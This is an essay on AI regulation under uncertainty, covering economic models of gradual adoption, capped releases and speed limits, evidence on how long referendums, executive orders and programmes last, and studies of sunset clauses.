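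People learn by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come, however few sectors have adopted the technology. If the initial probability is 20 percent and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and about 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch once

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss,

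where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, η is the probability that the sector would be stuck, and the loss is the present value of what it would suffer. Sectors with little potential for harm switch first. The others follow as μ falls.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the result with a 20 percent initial risk, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a one-in-two chance that a sector cannot switch back. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. Their condition implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

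In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its capacity for harm grows with its productivity, so being stuck with it would do more damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more relative to the present, so a few years' delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit. If the possible damage is less than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

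Firms left alone adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems. If regulators can't set separate taxes, they can still help by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Either policy should change as evidence arrives. The ideal tax eventually falls to zero if people learn about the risk faster than the technology grows. Otherwise, it eventually rises.

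### When only use brings news

The case for delay depends heavily on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that learning depends on adoption. The model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b per unit, and if the technology is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance that a planner discovers the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

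If the planner can withdraw the technology, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where μ is again the probability of harm and δ is the discount factor. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the second-period benefit, which the planner collects only if the technology proves safe. A planner may therefore accept an expected loss at first in order to find out. If the planner can't withdraw the technology, everything adopted in the first period goes on doing damage after bad news, so a partial rollout can be best. The table applies Gans's payoffs with b = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.9.

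| Probability of harm | Best first-period adoption if nobody can learn | If deployment teaches and is reversible | If deployment teaches and is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All | All | 78% |
| 52% | None | All | 46% |
| 60% | None | All | None |

Learning from irreversible deployment makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can make a mildly pessimistic one bolder. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of the paper, concedes that the argument for deploying AI quickly weakens if nobody can "un-deploy" it.

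The right assumption about learning depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory testing works well for drugs and building materials, but poorly where people change their behaviour in response, as with a social media algorithm whose short-term effects look harmless. Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction 40 years earlier. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting it down. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether an AI model helps someone make a pathogen, but not how many people will lose their jobs. The harms most likely to be permanent are often ones that researchers can investigate before release, which strengthens the case for restricting release until they have done so. Loss of human control is harder to classify, because Yudkowsky doubts how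 much researchers can learn about it from weaker systems.

Spending on measures that limit harm after the fact, such as better cybersecurity or unemployment insurance, reduces d. In Gans's model, the effect on adoption depends on how people learn. If they learn in the laboratory and adoption is irreversible, a smaller d allows faster adoption. If they learn from reversible deployment, a smaller d weakens the reason to hurry, because a planner who can cope with the harm gains less from discovering it early.

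In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyze a developer who can learn by first releasing a model to a limited group. A larger group makes the test more likely to reveal something but exposes more people. The developer is more optimistic about harm than the regulator, and only the developer knows how optimistic. The usual economic remedy of taxing the harm therefore fails. A tax charged afterwards on actual damage deters too little because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay it. A tax charged beforehand on expected damage would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, so they would pretend to be pessimistic.

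Capping the size of the test group avoids the problem because the cap applies equally to optimistic and pessimistic developers, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The regulator either allows full release or sets a cap, and after seeing the results either approves the model or orders its withdrawal. Economists at first found it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about social risks, according to Guerreiro and colleagues, who now cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model.

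Their scheme assumes that the regulator can end a bad release. If release is irreversible, the second stage disappears and the regulator can only allow or forbid each model at the start. Publishing a model's weights comes close to this case, since nobody can recall the copies. A law that allows a model now and reviews it later protects the public much less from a downloadable model than from one that runs on the developer's computers.

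### Quotas and speed limits

Regulators usually know less than the firms they regulate, and they may not know what those firms could learn. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome across everything the firm might learn. In their model, the firm develops a technology step by step, learns privately as it goes, and can stop at any time. It wants to go further than society would on the same evidence, because it bears less of the harm or takes more of the gain. Knowledge is the irreversible element, since people who have learned how to build a bomb keep that ability.

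The best rule is a fixed fee for taking part, no charge for each step, and a hard quota that the firm may not exceed. Below the quota, the regulator can trust the firm's decision to stop, but not its decision to continue. If the firm is keener on the technology than society is, evidence bad enough to make the firm stop would make society want to stop too. A charge for each step would make the decision to stop less reliable, since the firm might stop to avoid the charge even when the evidence was good.

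The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which a firm is hopeful enough to continue but a regulator with the same evidence would stop. This can develop naturally when a technology's harms are rare and extreme. Every step without a disaster is mildly reassuring, and in the worst case the reassurance builds just fast enough to keep the firm going. A steady tax doesn't prevent this, and society's possible loss has no upper limit. When the regulator is also learning, the quota should rise or fall with the regulator's beliefs. An expert regulator can therefore set a better quota, which agrees with Winter and Bullock's emphasis on building staff and knowledge first.

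In a second paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn both by using a technology and by waiting. A firm chooses how far to scale the technology in each period and can never scale it back. The rule that performs best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology may grow in each period and changes with what the regulator learns. The regulator sets the limit by working out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in direct control.

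A firm may go slower than the speed limit because it has received bad news or because it wants to keep the option of stopping. Either way, society gains at least as much from the delay as the firm does, so once the limit stops the firm from going too fast, its private knowledge can only help society. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a speed limit has a further benefit if researchers can make the technology safer in the meantime. The limit would give technical safety work time to succeed, so policy and research are only partly alternatives.

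| Model | How people learn | What can't be undone | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Waiting | Adoption, in some sectors | Gradual adoption, using taxes or temporary bans by sector |
| Gans | Deployment | Nothing in one version, all adoption in the other | Fast adoption if reversible and not too likely to do harm; often partial adoption if irreversible |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited release | Nothing, in the main version | A capped test, then approval or withdrawal |
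| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024 | Development | Knowledge from research | A fixed fee and a quota that moves with the regulator's beliefs |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026 | Deployment or development, and waiting | Scaling | An adaptive speed limit |

All five models assume that a regulator can raise or lower a tax, move a quota or end a ban at no cost and without anyone's approval, even when the technology is hard to reverse. The models support revocable rules in one important respect, because the best policy changes as people learn, and a law that fixed today's limit for decades would perform badly. But they can't show that real governments would make the right changes.

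### Time consistency and credible commitment

A policy is time-consistent if the government will still want to carry it out when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who made the problem of time inconsistency famous in 1977, gave the example of a flood plain. A government may announce that it won't build flood defences there, so that nobody builds houses. But if people build there anyway, the government will want to protect them, so people who foresee this will build.

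AI companies could reason the same way. If a government threatens to shut down a system that proves harmful, a company may try to make the system so widely used that a shutdown would hurt millions of customers. Acemoglu and Lensman mention a related problem in a footnote. A tax on AI users after a disaster may not be a credible threat, because every firm that can stop using the technology will already have done so, and the tax would change nothing.

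Koh and Sanguanmoo identify three ways in which a rule can fail this test. A firm may slow down or speed up to influence the next rule. The regulator may learn that a danger it once guarded against is impossible, and relax the protection. Or the technology may reach a scale at which the regulator no longer wants to enforce the limit. They prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, only the adaptive speed limit both has the best worst-case guarantee and avoids all three failures. Some other rules with the same guarantee reward a firm for going right up to the limit. A regulator would later want to remove that reward so that a firm with bad news would feel free to stop early. The regulator has no such reason to change the adaptive limit, because in each period it is already what the regulator would choose afresh. Guerreiro and colleagues' scheme needs no binding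 promise either, since the regulator decides on approval only after seeing the test results.

These results concern promises that the regulator itself might break. Firms also have to predict what later governments will do, and they invest less in complying with a rule they expect to end. Suppose a piece of testing equipment costs 4 and saves a company 1 in each year that a rule remains in force, starting now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent rule makes the equipment worth 10. If the rule has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, the equipment is worth about 5.3, and the company still buys it. The company doesn't buy it if the yearly chance is below about 83 percent. If the rule were certain to last one four-year presidential term and then end, the equipment would be worth only 3.4, so the company would accept higher running costs until the election instead of buying it.

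Expectations affect firms even before a law changes. Gans cites research that found patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that courts or legislators would extend product liability. If firms react this strongly to rules that might be introduced, they probably also react to the chance that a rule will be repealed. This effect can reinforce itself, because a rule achieves less when firms hold back, and its poor results become an argument for repeal.

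Firms invest less in meeting a rule they expect to be repealed, and this is the main drawback of revocability that option-value arguments tend to omit. Its seriousness depends on why firms expect repeal. If they believe that a government will withdraw a safety rule only when the danger proves unreal, they will invest less, but partly for a good reason, since some of the equipment would turn out to be useless. If they expect repeal because power will change hands, they will underinvest even where the danger is real. A government can reduce the problem by committing in advance to what evidence would change a rule, while leaving the rule itself open to change. Under the adaptive quota, for example, firms know what will determine next year's limit, even though they can't know the limit itself.

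### What the models leave out

The models' largest omission is politics. Each has a single regulator whose goals never change, so the rule changes only when the evidence does. In practice, an election can replace that regulator with one who cares more about growth or less about catastrophe. The proof that a speed limit is time-consistent shows only that a regulator with the original goals would keep to the plan. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

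The models also assume more knowledge than deep uncertainty allows. Even the worst-case models start from a probability of harm that the firm and the regulator share. Koh and Sanguanmoo report that estimates of AI's extreme risks differed by a factor of about 100 within the middle half of forecasters in one survey. Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusions depend heavily on the initial probability of disaster. If it is 1 percent instead of 20, with everything else in their slower-growth case unchanged, their condition implies full adoption after about nine years instead of 40.

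Learning can also mislead. In an earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo warn that a run without disasters can produce growing confidence in a technology whose harms are rare and extreme. They later write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments now looks premature, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. They may be right, but this is the kind of confidence they warned about. Years without a disaster are good evidence of safety only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused one by now.

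A regulator may make honest mistakes. Guerreiro and colleagues measure social welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so in their model a cap can't be too strict. In reality, a regulator who is too pessimistic would keep useful products from the public, and the developer's optimism would have been correct. The worked example gives some idea of how much error a temporary ban can tolerate. Let q again be the probability that the government lifts the ban when the technology is good, and let r be the probability that it lifts the ban when the technology is bad. The ban is then worth

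6.3q − 5.4r.

If the government reaches the right verdict 55 percent of the time, whichever verdict is right, the ban is slightly better than allowing the technology at once. The ban can therefore be the better choice even when the evidence is not very good, as long as the government responds to it.

Capture can break that link. Guerreiro and colleagues name it as a significant risk but leave it out of their model. It could raise r by getting bans on dangerous products lifted, or lower q if established firms wanted to keep a good rival product off the market. Suppose that lobbying, or a change of government, makes the ban equally likely to end whether the technology is good or bad. Then q equals r, and the ban is worth 0.9q. That is always less than the 1 from allowing the technology immediately, even if the government's scientists have learned whether the technology is good or bad.

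## How long laws and executive orders last

The objection to AI policy is based on the assumption that later governments will probably undo it, while Winter and Bullock expect regulation to last. Researchers have measured how often governments repeal state referendum results, presidential orders and federal programmes, and for all three the rate is lower than the objection implies.

### Close referendums

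The best evidence comes from a paper the economist Zach Freitas-Groff wrote at Stanford (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). He tracked what happened to more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, using only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50 percent.

Policies that pass are generally more popular than policies that fail, so simply comparing them would confuse the effect of passing with the effect of popularity. Comparing only close votes largely avoids this problem. A policy that won 50.3 percent of the vote and one that won 49.7 percent probably had about the same support, and the weather on polling day could have decided which passed. If far more of the narrow winners than the narrow losers are in force decades later, passage itself is the likely reason. Economists call this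 method a regression discontinuity design because they estimate how much a later outcome jumps at the threshold for passing.

Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy raised its chance of being in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Many policies that narrowly lost did eventually become law, mostly in the first few years or decades after the vote. A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly lost.

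Supporters who win a close vote gain the gap of about 40 points, since some of these policies would have become law anyway. A campaign for a policy that nobody else would have proposed may achieve more. Freitas-Groff estimates that such a campaign, if successful, has an effect of around 60 points, on the strong assumption that passing a policy has the same lasting effect on the first attempt as on any later one.

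Charities that fund policy work had typically assumed that a win kept a policy in place for about five extra years. Freitas-Groff thinks the average is probably at least 100. He got that figure by extending the curve beyond his data, and only the oldest votes provide evidence about what happens after a century, so the results for 20 and 40 years are more reliable. When a reader objected that a policy can stop mattering while it is still in force, he replied that 50 to 100 years might be reasonable but five to ten was still far too low.

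Persistence may be weaker for policies that win easily. In a simulation Freitas-Groff added to the latest version of the paper, persistence at 100 years was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 percent support, because popular policies that fail at first are more likely to pass later. He found similar persistence in smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums outside the United States.

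### Fading attention

Surprisingly, a policy that nearly half the voters opposed can survive for a century. This does not seem to be because most such policies are too trivial for anyone to bother repealing. Freitas-Groff rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of its effect on state budgets, but neither measure predicted how long the policy lasted. He also tried excluding policies that had arguably become obsolete, which made the gap larger because legislators often repeal such policies.

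In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) argue that policies can also last because people adapt to them and then defend them. A farmer who receives a subsidy for one crop may buy machinery that is useless for any other. Losing the subsidy would then cost the farmer more than never having received it, so the farmer will pay more to keep it. They show that a policy can last this way even when a different sequence of policies would have left some people better off and nobody worse off.

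Freitas-Groff found no evidence that passing a policy by referendum built support for it or changed voters' minds. He thinks these policies last because attention fades. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then drifts back to normal. Repeal takes work, so the policy stays if nobody is interested enough to repeal it. Inattention also keeps narrowly defeated policies from passing later. A summary from Stanford IRiSS, the university's social science institute, describes the theory as one of "time-varying political interest".

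Policies persisted somewhat less if they affected more people directly or had received more news coverage before the election cycle, which is direct evidence for the theory that laws last because politicians pay little attention to them. A policy's topic, its political leaning and the state's rules for getting on the ballot made little difference, as one would expect if the cause is as general as inattention. But news coverage is only a rough measure of whether politicians care about a law, and the theory is appealing partly because other explanations failed.

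Persistence also seems weaker where lawmakers can adjust the strength of a policy. In Freitas-Groff's case studies of Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. One of his examples of persistence is that Oregon has long had an income tax and Washington has not, apparently because of choices the two states made nearly a century ago. But in March 2026, Washington's governor signed a 9.9 percent tax on household income above one million dollars, starting in 2028, according to the election reference site Ballotpedia. This fits the pattern for adjustable policies, because income tax measures had kept coming up over the decades, with voters rejecting seven of eight, and a tax on millionaires is much narrower than a general income tax. To pass it, the legislature made an exception to a ban on personal income taxes that it had approved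 two years earlier.

### Executive orders

Presidents have never revoked 74 percent of the non-ceremonial executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021, even though revoking an order, unlike repealing a law, doesn't require Congress. That figure comes from *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky 2024), which extended earlier data to nearly 6,500 orders. *The Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity* (Thrower 2017) explained the survival of orders by their features and by changes in the political climate after they were signed.

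That figure overstates how secure the orders are. Successors have had little time to revoke the recent ones, and an old order can stay on the books long after it has served its purpose. A more useful figure is the average risk that a president will revoke an order during the next full presidential term, which is 11 percent. The risk is about 4.5 points higher if the next president belongs to the other party, and about 3 points higher if the issuing president's party also controlled Congress. Both effects are large compared with the average, but even presidents from the other party leave most orders in place.

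More than half of the revoked orders were revoked by a president of the same party as the one who had signed them, and 29 percent by the same president, so most revocation is not partisan. Some of these revocations are probably the kind of correction that supporters of revocable rules hope for, since a president has no partisan reason to revoke his own order. Some must also be housekeeping, such as replacing an old order with an updated one.

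Executive orders last longer when they do something physical. Lowande and Poznansky looked separately at orders that release, move, alter or set aside government property or staff, for example by selling land or declassifying documents. Presidents later revoked 21 percent of these, compared with 30 percent of other orders. Revoking a physical order often achieves little. When President Biden paused construction of the wall on the Mexican border in 2021, miles of barrier were still standing and the government had to cancel contracts. Most orders were physical until the early 1950s, but only about one in five has been since the Reagan administration. Modern orders more often start policymaking processes or change how the executive branch runs. An order that tells agencies to write AI guidance belongs to this second group, which presidents revoke more often.

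An order can also last by changing who has political influence. *Persistent Unilateral Action* formally models a weak interest group that needs a sympathetic president to act first. The order strengthens the group and softens the opposition, so later presidents have less reason to reverse it. An order that required outside audits of AI models might last this way if it created an auditing industry large enough to lobby for its own survival.

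*Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that covers both amendments and revocations, gives a less reassuring picture of why presidents change executive orders. Of 2,951 orders issued between 1955 and 2013, presidents revoked 33 percent and substantially amended 11 percent. Presidents were most likely to revoke orders far from their own views, and salient or complex orders were more likely to change. The odds of revocation were 86 percent lower when the other party controlled Congress, and 83 percent lower when public disapproval of the president was 46 percent rather than 28 percent. A faulty order does the same harm whether or not the president is popular, so these patterns suggest that presidents revoke orders when they are politically strong enough to do so, which may not be when the orders fail.

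A president who wants to make a large change to an executive order usually revokes it, although amending it could be a less drastic way to correct mistakes. Fewer than 1 percent of amendments between 1949 and 2013 essentially rewrote an order.

### Statutes and federal programmes

Two political scientists, William Howell and Christopher Berry, tracked all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that they found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, and that these rates rose when control of Congress changed parties. Eliminations rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration. Howell was challenging the belief, common among academics, that a programme is practically permanent once Congress has enacted it.

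The yearly risks are still modest. In a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, a speaker said the same research found that a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years, including about a 1 percent chance of being ended outright. About 15 percent of programmes end within 20 years, and the risk falls sharply for those that last beyond the first decade or so. The speaker added that Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead reached a similar conclusion about the repeal of laws in their book *Congress in Reverse*. The chance of repeal rises for some time after the president signs a law.

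At those rates, a new programme has roughly a 30 percent chance of being altered or terminated within eight years, but only about an 8 percent chance of being terminated. Supporters of AI legislation should therefore worry more about Congress weakening a programme than abolishing it. AI safety rules may be less durable than these figures suggest, because many federal programmes pay people who will defend them, while the benefits of a rule against catastrophe are spread thinly across the public.

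### Whether the right policies get repealed

These findings weaken the claim that policy gains vanish at the next election. They equally weaken the hope that governments will correct their mistakes, because a mistaken policy can also last for decades once people stop paying attention to it. Stanford IRiSS draws the pessimistic conclusion that many policies are out of line with social welfare. A legislature that passes a doubtful rule and expects to fix it later is relying on people to keep paying attention, which they usually don't.

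Survival rates alone can't show whether repeal is selective. The rule in the earlier example has a 60 percent chance of being good, and it gains 10 if good and loses 10 if bad, so its expected value is 2 if lawmakers entrench it. Suppose they instead leave such rules open to repeal, and later governments repeal one in five.

| Which rules governments repeal | Good rules that survive | Bad rules that survive | Value of a revocable rule |
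|---|---|---|---|
| Only bad ones | 100% | 50% | 4 |
| Good and bad equally often | 80% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Only good ones | 67% | 100% | 0 |

A researcher who knew only that 80 percent of the rules had survived could not tell these cases apart. The researcher would also have to judge how well each policy worked before it was kept or repealed, and then compare how often successes and failures survived. The studies of orders and programmes instead relate repeal to party control, public opinion and features of the policy such as its length or subject.

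The removal of obsolete policies in Freitas-Groff's data is selective repeal of a sort, though the easiest sort, since few people will fight for a law that no longer does anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes a case at the other extreme, involving a notice about union membership. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Each reversal came within about six weeks of an inauguration. The timing suggests that the change of party was the cause, and it is hard to see what anyone could have learned about the notices in those weeks.

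Repeals that follow a change of party are not necessarily indiscriminate, because voters may have removed the old government for its failing policies. *Electoral Turnovers*, a study of national elections worldwide between 1946 and 2018, offers some support for this more hopeful view. It compares countries where the governing side narrowly lost with countries where it narrowly won, and finds that a change of power improved several measures of national performance. But the improvement could also come from new leaders being more competent or less corrupt, even if they repeal good and bad rules alike.

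### Applying the evidence to AI

AI policies will probably be less persistent than the typical referendum policy. Freitas-Groff expects policies to persist less if they attract more interest after they pass, and attention to AI is more likely to grow than to fade as the systems become more capable. Many AI rules are also easy to tighten or loosen by changing a cost threshold or the number of reports that a company must file. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state passed the milder SB 53, which fits Freitas-Groff's observation that failed proposals often return in a weaker form. If that is common, winning or losing a vote on AI will matter less than his headline figure implies.

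Partisanship adds to the risk, especially for executive orders. As Thrower noted in *Trump’s executive orders can make change*, Trump's orders at the start of his second term aimed to undo much of Biden's legacy, and he revoked Biden's AI safety order, among others. An average risk of 11 percent is a poor guide to the risk for an order that a presidential candidate has promised to revoke.

Attention could still help correct AI rules, because people are more likely to notice a failing rule on AI than one on a subject nobody follows, and they may push harder to change it. Whether they would change it for the right reasons is less clear, since the same attention attracts lobbyists and party leaders. Less prominent parts of AI law, such as protections for employees who report dangers or a statutory basis for a testing centre, may last, as ordinary policies do, because few people think about them.

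The speed of AI development also limits the value of a long-lasting law. Freitas-Groff warned that a policy may stop mattering while it is still in force, and gave the arrival of transformative AI as a possible reason. If the most dangerous systems arrive within ten years, a rule needs to survive the next two or three elections and still fit the technology, not last 40 or 100 years. The programme figures suggest that a statute has a good chance of surviving through those elections, but they can't show whether a definition written for this year's models will still cover the dangerous ones.

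## Experiments and statistics on laws that expire

Most of the policies that Freitas-Groff followed stayed in force because nobody made the effort to repeal them. With a sunset clause, a law ends unless lawmakers act to keep it. Advocates expect these clauses to make laws easier to pass, give lawmakers better evidence when they decide a law's future, and get rid of bad laws. A clause can do one of these things without the others, and it does harm if it helps a bad law pass and the legislature then renews that law out of habit.

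### How an expiry date shifts the burden

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if nobody acts. A federal law in the United States normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, so any one of them can usually block the repeal of a permanent law or the renewal of a law with a sunset clause. The First Congress debated this when it considered the Impost Act, which taxed imports. Some members thought the act needed no expiry date because a later Congress could repeal it. Elbridge Gerry replied that without one, the president or a single house could prevent the repeal. The final act included an expiry date.

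To see the size of the effect, suppose the House, the Senate and the president each support a good law with a probability of 80 percent and a bad law with a probability of 40 percent, and decide independently. A good permanent law has less than a 1 percent chance of being repealed (0.2³), because all three must turn against it. A good temporary law has about a 51 percent chance of being renewed (0.8³), because all three must still support it. The table uses the earlier stakes, in which the law has a 60 percent chance of being good and gains or loses 10. It leaves out the first term, which is the same whether the law is permanent or temporary.

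| | Good law survives | Bad law survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, politicians can partly tell good from bad | 99% | 78% | 2.8 |
| Sunset, politicians can partly tell good from bad | 51% | 6% | 2.8 |
| Permanent, politicians support either kind 60% of the time | 94% | 94% | 1.9 |
| Sunset, politicians support either kind 60% of the time | 22% | 22% | 0.4 |

When politicians can partly tell good laws from bad, laws with and without a sunset clause happen to be worth the same at 60 percent confidence. The clause is better below that level and worse above it. This fits Gersen's view that temporary laws suit subjects on which the first decision is likely to be wrong. When politicians can't tell good laws from bad, the clause removes most of the law's value. In practice, the two houses and the president don't decide independently. If one party controls all three, they will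 tend to keep or drop a law together, and the expiry date will matter less.

Other devices resemble a sunset clause but have a different default. A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule, but the rule stays in force unless they change or repeal it. American law, for example, requires the Federal Communications Commission to review its rules for telecommunications providers every two years. A pilot is a trial run meant for learning, as when New York allowed cameras in its courtrooms for an experimental period in 1987. Congress used a trigger in 2010, when it voted to end the "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" policy on gay people in the military but made the repeal depend on a review by the Department of Defense.

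A law with a conditional sunset expires on a set date unless it meets a stated condition, such as an official finding that it works. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, note that the drafters still have to decide what happens after a favourable finding. If renewal also requires a vote, a law that has passed its test will end if the legislature does not act, whereas automatic renewal would keep it in force.

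### Winning votes

The main statistical evidence that expiry dates help bills pass is Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel's 2015 study of the 110th Congress (2007–2009). According to Underhill and Ayres, the study used a random sample of 1,025 bills, about 31 percent of which had some time limit. Congress passed 13 percent of the bills with time limits and 5 percent of the permanent ones. Fagan and Bilgel estimate that adding a sunset clause raises a bill's probability of passing by about 60 percent, or by about 20 percent if the bill already has another time limit.

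Their model assumes that temporary bills take less effort to enact, which is close to the point in dispute. The two groups of bills may also differ in other ways, because Congress often puts time limits on programmes that most members want to continue. The figures cover only one Congress, and they can't show whether an expiry clause wins over a bill's opponents.

The law professors Underhill and Ayres designed an experiment to find that out. In autumn 2019 they paid 1,639 American adults three dollars each to read online about one proposed federal law and answer questions about it. The law concerned either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They randomly assigned each participant a liberal, neutral or conservative version. On overdoses, the liberal law legalised supervised injection sites, the neutral one trained people who respond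 to overdoses, and the conservative one raised the penalties for possession. They also randomly varied whether the law had no expiry date, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. Participants rated their support for the law from 1 to 7.

| Average support (1–7) | Liberal law | Neutral law | Conservative law |
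|---|---|---|---|
| No sunset | 4.75 | 5.64 | 3.54 |
| Standard sunset | 4.49 | 5.56 | 3.87 |
| Conditional sunset | 4.68 | 5.50 | 3.92 |

Across all the laws, neither clause made a significant difference. Both raised support for conservative laws by 0.3 to 0.4 points, but average support for those laws stayed just below the midpoint of the scale. Liberals became more willing to accept conservative laws that had a sunset clause, but conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because one side makes a concession that the other doesn't return. This may be because conservatives trust the clause less. Among participants whose law had an expiry date, conservatives thought it more likely than liberals did that Congress would keep the law even if it failed (3.6 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale).

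The difference between the parties is a hypothesis that needs further testing. Underhill and Ayres had predicted that both sides would respond equally, and they looked for explanations only after seeing the data. They ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, and the difference was only marginally significant until they controlled for participants' own politics. Both of the laws' goals also appealed more to liberals. The finding that expiry dates did not raise support overall is more reliable, because the sample was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. But the participants were online workers, and legislators who bargain with each other may value an expiry date more than these participants did.

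Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, found something similar in Israel. In 2016 they asked members of an online panel, roughly representative of Jewish Israelis, whether the security service should be allowed to use physical means when interrogating Jewish citizens suspected of terrorism. In an experiment with 1,206 people, 60 percent approved a new policy when it was temporary and 55 percent when it was permanent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment with 402 people, about 53 percent approved the policy, whether it had a six-month limit or no stated limit. When those who rejected the unlimited policy were then offered a six-month version, 11 percent approved it.

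An expiry date seems to matter more when people can compare it with the alternatives. In a third experiment, 395 people chose whether to reject the policy, approve it for one of three temporary periods, or approve it permanently. Forty-four percent chose a temporary period, 17.5 percent chose permanent approval and 39 percent rejected the policy. In total, 61 percent approved it, temporarily or permanently, which was close to the 55 to 60 percent who approved a new policy in the first experiment. The temporary options may therefore have drawn as many people away from permanent approval as from rejection.

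An expiry date can also help a bill pass without changing anyone's mind. Rebecca Kysar explains in *Lasting Legislation* that congressional rules favour temporary tax laws because such laws appear to cost less. Estimates put the cost of the 2017 Republican tax cuts at 1.5 trillion dollars over ten years with expiry dates and 2.2 trillion without them. The lower figure helped the bill qualify for a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where no Democrat voted for the bill. Congress made most of the expiring income tax cuts permanent in 2025.

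Expiry dates probably do help some bills to pass, then, but the experiments suggest that they persuade fewer opponents than their advocates suppose.

### Evidence at renewal time

Gersen gives three reasons to expect a better decision the second time. Legislators will know at least as much on the expiry date as they did at the start. Fear will have had time to fade, which matters because people tend to overestimate dangers that are recent or easy to picture. And lobbyists who will have to come back for a renewal have a reason not to mislead the legislature. Venture capitalists similarly fund a young company in stages, so that they can stop if it disappoints them. Gersen warns that legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary.

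He tests these ideas on two laws that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Within six weeks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's powers against terrorism and set about half of the new powers to expire at the end of 2005. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act took much longer. Insurers lost an estimated 30 to 60 billion dollars from the attacks, compared with about 19 billion from Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, stopped covering terrorism, and property owners faced huge price increases or could find no cover. The cost of insuring one New York county's football stadium rose from 52,000 dollars to 395,000. Under the act, the federal government agreed to share the cost of future attacks with insurers for three years.

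The insurance law did not support the theory very well. Congress took about fifteen months to pass it, and by then the market had largely recovered, so the delay had already guarded against overreaction. The prospect of a renewal vote didn't make the industry candid either. Its witnesses told Congress that private insurers could handle natural disasters but not terrorism, though insurers had been asking Congress for similar federal support against natural disasters for years. Gersen admits that this is "something of an embarrassment" for part of the theory.

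He also points out that the effects of a temporary law can be a poor guide to those of a permanent one. Insurers who expected federal support to end after three years may have behaved differently from insurers who could count on it. Similarly, if AI companies underinvest in complying with a testing rule that they expect to lapse, the government will learn little about what the rule would cost or achieve if it lasted.

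Congress deliberated before renewing each law. It extended the insurance scheme in 2005 on somewhat stricter terms and with a new expiry date. In March 2006, after an intense debate and a three-month extension, it renewed most of the expiring PATRIOT Act powers. Gersen calls the overall record "somewhat mixed". Two laws from the same crisis are too few to settle the question, especially without similar permanent laws for comparison.

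Other case studies are less favourable. Motsenok and colleagues cite work by John Finn and John Ip, who examined security laws with sunset clauses and found that legislatures often extended them without new information or further debate. When such a law did end, it was often because of a political change unrelated to the clause.

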